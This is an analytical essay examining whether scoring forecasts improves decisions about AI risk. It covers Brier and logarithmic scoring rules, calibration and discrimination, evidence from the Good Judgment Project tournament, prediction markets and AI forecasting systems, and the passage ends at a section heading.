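# Do institutions that score their own forecasts make better decisions about AI risk?

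## What is claimed, and how a forecast is scored

Scored forecasting means writing down a prediction as a probability, with a date, and later checking it against what happened. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, took it up around 2016. Its internal write-up for a proposed grant includes an optional table for predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives the example of a staff member who is 70% confident that the grantee will reach its first milestone within a year. After the grant is approved, the forecast goes into a database. Once the date has passed, the same staff member determines whether the event happened. A dashboard then shows how often that person's 70% predictions have come true. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, keeps a similar database, with 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Some intelligence agencies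 and companies have tried similar systems.

Making and scoring forecasts is meant to improve decisions, and Prieto lists several reasons to do it. Checking forecasts may make later ones more accurate. Numbers are also clearer than words, since "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. A written expectation gives the funder a fair baseline for judging the grantee. And where nobody can measure what a grant achieved, the funder can at least check whether its predictions were right.

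Open Philanthropy also funds work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where forecasts are harder to check. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, contrasts the funder's estimate of a 20% chance that a particular campaign would succeed with its estimate of a 10% chance that a certain sort of AI technology would arrive within 20 years. A funder that backs many campaigns soon learns whether its estimates were good. The worst outcomes from AI are rare, distant and disputed, and a funder may have to commit its money long before it can check its forecasts of them.

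### The four premises

The argument that scoring forecasts improves decisions about AI risk needs four things to be true.

1. Scoring makes forecasts more accurate. People who see their scores should come to predict better than similar people who do not, and the improvement should carry over from practice questions to the ones their work depends on. It would count against this if both groups did equally well, or if the people with good scores had simply been good from the start.

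2. Scoring does not spoil what gets predicted. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather. A grantmaker's staff could also pick easy questions or settle doubtful cases in their own favour. A drift towards safe and trivial predictions once scores matter would be evidence against the premise.

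3. More accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. This fails if decision-makers ignore the forecasts, if they would have chosen the same thing anyway, or if the forecasts answer the wrong question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given policy would change that chance. The essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a highly ranked forecaster, goes further. Its author objects to starting with forecasting and then looking for decisions it might improve, when one ought to start with the problem.

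4. All of this holds for AI risk. It would not if the events that matter settle too late to teach anyone anything, or if skill on short-range questions does not transfer to them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to judge for accuracy at all.

Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. A contest can show that practice improves forecasts, but not what a funder then did with them. Some of Prieto's reasons, however, hold even if scoring improves nobody's accuracy. For example, a number is still clearer than "seems likely".

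### The Brier and logarithmic scores

If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier penalty is (p − y)². A forecaster's Brier score is the average penalty over all their settled forecasts. If the staff member says 70% and the grantee reaches the milestone, the penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the grantee misses, it is 0.49. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so his figures are twice as large as those in common use now.

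The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. For a forecast probability p, the penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 if the grantee succeeds and 1.20 if it fails. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalizes misplaced certainty more harshly. A forecaster who gives a 100% probability to something that then fails to happen receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Both scores are widely used. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

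For rare events, the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a true chance of 1% a year, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 5%. Over many years the Brier score favours the first, whose forecast is off by about one percentage point, over the second, whose forecast is off by four. The logarithmic score favours the second because it depends more on ratios, and a forecast a hundred times too low does worse than one five times too high. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data, and advise choosing the score to suit the application.

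*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) connects the choice of scoring rule to decisions through action thresholds. An action threshold is the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. A cheap precaution against a catastrophe has a threshold near 0, so a funder worried about catastrophes has some reason to look at both scores.

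### Why honest forecasts score best

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Say the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. They expect a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q, and of p² with probability 1 − q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

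The stated forecast does not affect q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty left in the event as the forecaster sees it. The term (p − q)² is the expected penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. A staff member who believes 70% but writes 90% to make a grant look attractive has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as for writing 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for misstatement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

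Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, including the gap between p and y without squaring. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If they claimed 100%, they would expect a gap of only 0.30, so exaggerating improves their expected score. Gneiting and Raftery describe the equivalent rule, which they call the linear score, as improper despite its intuitive appeal. Brier wanted a score that prevented this. He wrote that, under his, a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

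The guarantee applies only to someone who already has a question to forecast and wants the lowest expected penalty. It does not cover which questions people choose to forecast or how much work they put into answering them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, sometimes called resolution, is the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. Prieto imagines a stock market in which half of all shares rise each month. An investor who gives every share a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but cannot use those forecasts to make money.

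A standard formula pulls the two apart. In the version that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

If a share b of all the events happened, the outcome variance is b(1 − b). The other two terms use forecasts grouped by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of a group's events that happened and the overall share b. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the share of a group's events that happened and the group's stated probability. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.

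Suppose someone gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six happen. Six penalties of 0.04 and four of 0.64 average 0.28. The outcome variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination is zero because all ten forecasts are the same, and the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so the formula also gives 0.24 − 0 + 0.04 = 0.28. Forecasting 60% for every event would have scored 0.24. The table adds two forecasters with some discrimination. Each splits the events into a likelier five, of which four happen, and a less likely five, of which two happen.

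| Forecasts on the same ten questions | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on the likelier five, 40% on the rest | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% on the likelier five, 20% on the rest | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Two of these forecasters score 0.24, but the one who says 100% and 20% is more useful than the one who says 60% every time and knows nothing about the individual questions. The more useful forecaster knows a good deal but is overconfident. A manager who noticed the pattern could read 100% as 80% and 20% as 40%, which would lower the score to 0.20. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* bases the formula on this kind of correction. Calibration error is the amount by which the correction lowers the score, and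 discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate, the overall share of events that happened.

Outcome variance depends on the questions, not the forecaster. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains it as the score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time. In Brier's example, it rained three times out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Nobody knows the base rate of a new set of questions in advance. Weather forecasters can estimate it from climate records, but a funder predicting unfamiliar events has much less evidence to use.

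Real scores need to be compared carefully for the same reason. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit and found a Brier score of 0.074, which is outcome variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, with discrimination of only 0.037. Outcome variance was close to its maximum of 0.25 for both, so it does not explain the gap. But the analysts may have faced more predictable questions, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same forecasts.

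Merkle and Hartman point out that the formula suits repeated events of one kind, such as rain, so it is harder to use in any organisation with varied work. In a mixed set of questions about elections, epidemics and share prices, the base rate of "yes" depends partly on how someone worded each question. Asking whether a grantee will miss its milestone, rather than reach it, does not change the Brier score but can change the discrimination figure.

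### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

If the grantee misses its milestone, that does not mean the 70% forecast was wrong or the grant was a mistake. If success would have been worth three times the cost, a 70% chance justified the money. Decision analysts treat this as elementary, but most people find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, with an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient had died, although the odds were the same.

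Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw one version. The gap was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are still some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result can reasonably raise suspicion when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that results can correct the probabilities used in later, similar decisions. Scored forecasts help with both, since they record what people believed at the time and collect many outcomes together. But they cannot establish from one result whether one decision was good. This makes it hard to test whether more accurate forecasts lead to better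 decisions. Good outcomes at an organisation that scores its forecasts would not be enough. One would want to show that its choices were better given what it could have known, or compare enough choices for luck to even out. Decisions about catastrophic risk offer few chances to do that.

### Tournaments, markets and deep uncertainty

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people forecast the same questions so that the organisers can compare their scores and rank them. The best known was a four-year contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Merkle and Hartman describe competitors updating their probabilities daily on hundreds of questions about topics such as elections, regime change and the spread of disease.

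In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens, and a price of 70 cents serves as a forecast of 70%. Traders make or lose money instead of receiving a score. The sceptical essay *Against prediction markets* summarises the argument for such markets as the claim that markets should be efficient.

Both methods produce a number, and some researchers doubt that plans should be based on a number when the parties disagree deeply enough. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. RAND criticises the habit of predicting first and then acting on the prediction, which it thinks leads to overconfidence.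 It recommends policies that do tolerably well across many plausible futures and that people can adjust as they learn more.

AI risk fits the definition fairly well. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Each of them can still state a probability for a defined event, and anyone can score it if it becomes clear whether the event happened. But until then the group has no agreed probability to act on, and Sarma and colleagues would have planners use the forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for.

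## Whether keeping score makes forecasters more accurate

Keeping score could improve an organisation's forecasts in several ways. Staff might learn from their results. Managers might discover who forecasts well and rely on those people more. Someone might combine many forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. Only learning makes individuals better at forecasting. The main source of evidence on these effects is the IARPA tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, because the winning team ran experiments during it.

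### How the tournament worked

A report from the US National Academy of Sciences had called for intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, and IARPA launched the tournament in response. Five university-based research groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for the same events. The Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania.

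*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. The first year began with 1,593 people who stated probabilities directly and 653 who traded in a prediction market.

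IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. The 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418. Forecasters picked which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. Anyone who answered at least 25 in a year was paid $150, later raised to $250, regardless of accuracy. Forecasters could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard of the top 10% in their group.

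### Training and teams

The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The more effective of two training courses took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates where possible, and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year, the researchers called the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

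Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, so their scores are halved here to match the modern one. The average second-year scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open were as follows.

| Forecasters in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
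| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%. Working in a team cut it by 18%, and combining training with teamwork cut it by 28%. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. The gains from training were uneven, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports correlations with accuracy of 0.17 for training and 0.30 for teamwork. Squaring those figures gives roughly 3% and 9% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, so most of the variation came from other factors.

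Both calibration and discrimination improved, though calibration had less room to do so because the forecasters were already well calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the volunteers were overconfident by only about 3% over three years, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%. Discussion may be why teams helped, since people who commented more tended to be more accurate, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* reports that more cooperative teams outperformed less cooperative ones. But neither finding proves this, because keen forecasters may simply talk more.

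Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, which complicates all these comparisons. Someone who answers only easy questions, or waits until just before the deadline, when more is known, will score well without being especially skilled. The project's scoreboard encouraged some of this by giving anyone who skipped a question the group's average score for it, so forecasters had reason to answer only where they expected to beat the average. Mellers and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing people with others who had answered the same question. They also checked whether trained people and team members did better only because they made their first forecasts later or updated more often, and found that the effects remained.

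In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate a person's ability separately from their choice of questions and timing. In the models that fitted best, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing well which questions to forecast, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone would forecast the same events in the same period. Until someone runs it, the size of the training effect is uncertain. The critics' measure seems more relevant to a grantmaker, because staff who must forecast every grant before approving it cannot skip the hard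 ones or wait for news. Mellers's view fits better where analysts follow a situation for months and can revise their forecasts.

### Finding the good forecasters

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters, who were the first year's best performers, defied regression to the mean two years in a row. Regression to the mean is the slip back towards the average that happens whenever chance contributes to a ranking. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, they should have slipped back in the second.

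The superforecasters' advantage combines several effects, though. The project moved all of its top performers into elite teams, so nobody knows how they would have done alone or among ordinary colleagues. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answering 95 questions, compared with 1.6 and 61 for ordinary teams. Frequent updating cannot fully explain their advantage, because they were already well ahead in the first week of a question. But Hauenstein and colleagues found that superforecasters also differed from other forecasters in how they chose questions and timed their forecasts, which makes it hard to say what their skill consisted of.

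Forecasters who never joined an elite team provide cleaner evidence that skill lasts. Mellers, Stone and colleagues followed 743 people who took part in both years. They picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted about 15 on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions, which were spread across two years. People who did well on one region, type of question or time span tended to do well on others too.

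A modest number of settled forecasts can help show who forecasts well, at least when there are hundreds of people to compare. An organisation with a dozen forecasters would find fewer unusually good or bad ones and would have more trouble telling a small difference in skill from luck. It could also use tests to identify likely good forecasters before their forecasts settle. In the tournament, scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of about 0.22 with accuracy.

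### Combining forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy even if none of them learns anything. For any group of forecasts of one event,

average Brier penalty = penalty of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose one colleague says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%, which receives a penalty of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still score worse than the best of them, as it does here.

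Scores help when combining forecasts. Atanasov (2020) cites an earlier finding that giving more weight to people with better past performance made the combined forecast more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's best formula did this, and it also gave less weight to old forecasts and pushed the result away from 50%. This last step, called extremising, makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each reach 70% for partly separate reasons, their combined reasons support a forecast above 70%. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the project both developed its superforecasters' skills and relied on their judgements in the combined forecast.

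*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's lead over a simple average of the crowd to training, teams and prediction markets, elite teams, and formulas for combining forecasts. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the researchers measured training and teamwork by individual scores, while a combining formula only has a score for the group. The elite teams' results also reflected selection, teammates and effort together. Among individuals, the forecasters selected for elite teams had by far the largest advantage, followed by those in ordinary teams and then those who received training.

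### Whether feedback helps on its own

Learning from one's own scores is missing from that list, and the tournament's first experiments could not have detected it because every group received Brier scores. Comparisons between groups therefore show only what training and teamwork added for people who were already getting feedback. Any improvement in accuracy over time could have had many other causes, such as practice or easier questions. The correlation between accuracy and a test of abstract reasoning fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which might mean that practice was helping people with lower reasoning scores catch up. But forecasters were practicing and receiving feedback at the same time, so this result cannot separate the two effects.

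Laboratory studies have tested feedback more directly, and several found that it improved both calibration and discrimination. Many used students, short training and a single session. They provide some evidence that people can learn from scores, but little evidence about whether busy professionals will do so over several years.

The Good Judgment Project came closer to testing whether keeping score improves accuracy in the tournament's fourth season, when it ran an experiment on accountability. It gave 1,850 people the same 90 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to be judged in different ways.

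- Outcome accountability: forecasters answered only for their accuracy, and received new scores about three times a month.
- Process accountability: forecasters answered for how they worked. Half of their monthly score came from habits such as updating often and linking to evidence, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. They learned how questions had turned out, but saw a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season.
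- Hybrid accountability: forecasters answered equally for accuracy and process, and received both scores.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the results over 135 questions. On the modern scale, the outcome group scored 0.140, the hybrid group 0.150 and the process group 0.165. When scored individually, forecasters in the outcome group were ahead of those in the process group by only about 0.009, and that difference disappeared when the researchers used unsquared errors. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as one would expect if people were learning from their accuracy scores.

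The study still does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the groups also had different goals and the process group had a reason to spend time polishing written explanations. A further group received no feedback and was not accountable for anything. Its combined forecasts scored 0.205, far worse than the outcome group's 0.140, but the researchers had not assigned people to it at random and acknowledged that the groups were poorly matched. Researchers have yet to run the cleanest comparison, between people who receive accuracy scores and similar people who do not, over a long period.

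The one clear benefit of process accountability was that people's written reasons were more useful to other forecasters. Those who read them changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time when the writer was in the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group the writer was in. An organisation whose staff write for one another might therefore prefer the hybrid system, which lost little accuracy and passed on people's knowledge nearly as well.

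Accountability does not always improve accuracy. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reviews research in which it improved calibration under certain conditions. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that it generally failed to improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI policy can easily involve both randomness and political charge.

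### Fast and slow feedback

Professions that calibrate well tend to get quick, unambiguous results. Mellers and colleagues mention meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players judging whether they will make a contract, and people betting on horses. Someone who forecasts rain every day gets 365 answers a year to much the same question. The tournament's forecasters typically waited about three months for an answer, and a programme officer who predicts a grantee's progress may wait a year or more. Meteorologists also have physical models and long climate records, so their accuracy is not due to feedback alone.

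Experts have forecast poorly when results come slowly. Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tetlock in which professionals forecast political events up to five years ahead, starting from 1988. The professionals struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes chance. These forecasters might do better with regular scores, but they would have to wait years for each one.

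When events are rare, a single result can also mislead forecasters about their method. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams received an average penalty of 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 for untrained people working alone. The method was sound, and anyone who abandoned it because of that one score would probably have become less accurate.

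### Numbers instead of words

Scoring requires people to write down a number, which has some value in itself. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a test of whether such vagueness loses real information. Many analysts believe it doesn't, because they think nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics.

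Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the tournament. They rounded each forecast to match the phrases officials use, then compared the accuracy of the rounded forecasts with that of the originals. Phrases such as "we assess" mean only that something is probably true, so they split the scale into two parts. Low, moderate and high confidence split it into three. The official list of terms for US intelligence analysts, which runs from "remote" to "nearly certain", splits it into seven.

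The expected penalty for misstating a belief, (p − q)², gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a well-calibrated forecaster loses by rounding to categories. If beliefs are spread evenly along the scale and each is rounded to the midpoint of its category, the average penalty is the square of a category's width divided by 12. That is about 0.002 for seven equal categories, 0.009 for three and 0.021 for two. The penalty for two categories is larger than the 0.015 by which training improved the scores of people working alone in the middle weeks of a question.

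Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made forecasts less accurate, even with the seven-step list. This was not guaranteed, because real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated and rounding could help those whose probabilities are too extreme. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time spans or a particular scoring rule. In an earlier version of the work, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), they report that the people who lost most from rounding tended to have more skill, experience and training and to put in more effort. Education and ease with numbers mattered less.

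All the participants gave numbers, so the study does not compare them with people who forecast in words. It does weaken the idea that percentages in this field convey no information.

### When good forecasts are cheap

For most of the tournament's history, the practical question was how to get better forecasts from people, but software can now produce forecasts close to the best human ones. De Neufville, who had judged a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they have come close. The standings he presents from that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems, show AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that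 no AI had won it before.

Metaculus also compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Selecting forecasters by their records and combining their forecasts seems to improve accuracy with machines, as it did with people.

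A second comparison supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a benchmark that asks people and AI systems the same kinds of questions. Some of those questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. On questions like these, an AI system could do about as well as a superforecaster by repeating the market price, but an organisation's own questions seldom have a market price to repeat.

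The cheapest systems forecast less accurately than the winners. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that combined a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a news search service. It would have ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. Specialist systems are also becoming easier to run. In *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), Lightning Rod advertises a forecasting model that needs only one graphics processor and that customers can run privately on their own data.

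A funder that wants a probability for a public event therefore has little reason to train its own staff to produce one. On internal questions, however, a programme officer may know that a grantee's director is about to leave, or that a team has missed its last two deadlines without telling anyone outside. An AI system can use this information only if somebody writes it down and gives the system access. Scoring can show whether such knowledge makes staff forecasts more accurate.

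Cheap AI forecasts make it easier to judge how well an organisation's staff forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster's record means little without another to compare it with, and most organisations have never had anyone to compare their staff with on their own questions. They could now have an AI system forecast every grant on the same day as the programme officer, and score both. If the officer does no better, the organisation can use the system's forecast and spend the officer's time on something else. If averaging the two forecasts beats the system alone, the officer's forecast adds useful information and is worth including.

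The organisation would also need such scores to check the forecasts it was buying. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four public forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts with a good average record elsewhere may still be inaccurate on the subjects a particular funder cares about.

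Staff also make many judgements that nobody will ever pose as a question to a machine, such as whether to trust an applicant's account of a setback. Practice on scored forecasts might improve these judgements too, but only if people learn from their scores and apply what they learn to a different kind of problem. The tournament provides much stronger evidence about how to find good forecasters than about whether people do either of these things.

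## How scoring changes what people predict

The tournament's organisers wrote and settled the questions, and the forecasters had little at stake beyond their scores. Inside an organisation, the same people often write the questions, forecast them, settle them and act on the answers. The proof that honest forecasts score best covers very little of this process. Scoring can distort forecasts at each step, though the evidence is much stronger for some distortions than for others.

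### Narrow questions

People can score a forecast only if they can tell whether the event happened, so scored questions tend to be precise, dated and narrow. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story gives the example of asking whether North Korea will test an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. But the organisation wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Story spent several years with the Good Judgment Project and often hears from leaders who want a tournament for their own staff, but he nearly always advises against it.

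He attributes the narrowing to what keeps players interested. Competitors want a fair contest with simple questions and no disputes about how they are resolved, and they don't much mind whether the answers are useful. An organisation that has to keep them playing will drift towards questions it cares less about.

Story's more serious objection is that a system that only answers set questions cannot warn of dangers nobody has thought to ask about. By the time someone knows enough to write the question, it may be too late. He recalls that during the pandemic his superforecaster friends worked out many useful things early, but mostly shared them in group chats, private briefings and tweets rather than on their official forecasting platform.

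Story also thinks tournaments cost too much. He puts the minimum at six figures, and writing and checking questions takes a lot of time. Most people dislike forecasting, so a small firm may struggle to find enough participants, though a firm with 100,000 employees needs only its keenest hundred. He still recommends tournaments for finding good forecasters, and for subjects on which people have strong reasons to lie or are too emotional to judge well.

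Traders' tastes decide the questions on public prediction markets. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined about 194,000 markets on the two dominant platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, for the magazine Asterisk (2026). Sports account for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80% on Polymarket. Schwarz removed the categories he considered useless, sorted the rest, and found 6,797 markets, or 3.5% of the total, that might help somebody make a decision.

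Of these, 2,821 track risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading between them. But a story must be prominent before it attracts enough traders to produce a credible price, so Schwarz concludes that the markets monitor known risks and do not detect new ones. Less exciting risks attract little money. In 2021 Kalshi launched weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended, and they averaged $8,000 of trading each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and pushed them past it. Schwarz also found a few dozen markets on AI, many of them about which company would have the top-ranked model on a given date. He doubts that anyone choosing a supplier or a regulation could learn much from them.

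Schwarz himself judged which markets were useful, and he runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which he expects to replace much of what markets do. His figures also reflect what gamblers enjoy rather than how scoring affects employees. A funder that makes forecasting part of the job does not need to entertain anyone, so it is freer to ask dull but important questions.

Early warning is also possible. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that he first learned of COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and changed his plans as a result. Metaculus does not depend on trading, so a question there can be informative before its subject is well known, provided someone thinks to ask it.

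Story is trying out a remedy at a forecasting group called the Swift Centre. The group starts with one large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and lets good forecasters work out the smaller questions themselves. They write comments alongside their probabilities and make many conditional forecasts, and the client receives a full briefing. Schwarz wants platforms to put more effort into writing questions. He mentions a contest announced by Mantic, an AI forecasting company, that judges a question partly by whether good forecasters disagree on the answer. Story offers no test of whether his briefings lead to earlier warnings or better decisions, and Mantic's measure could favour a question that is hard to answer but useless.

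### Easy questions and generous settlement

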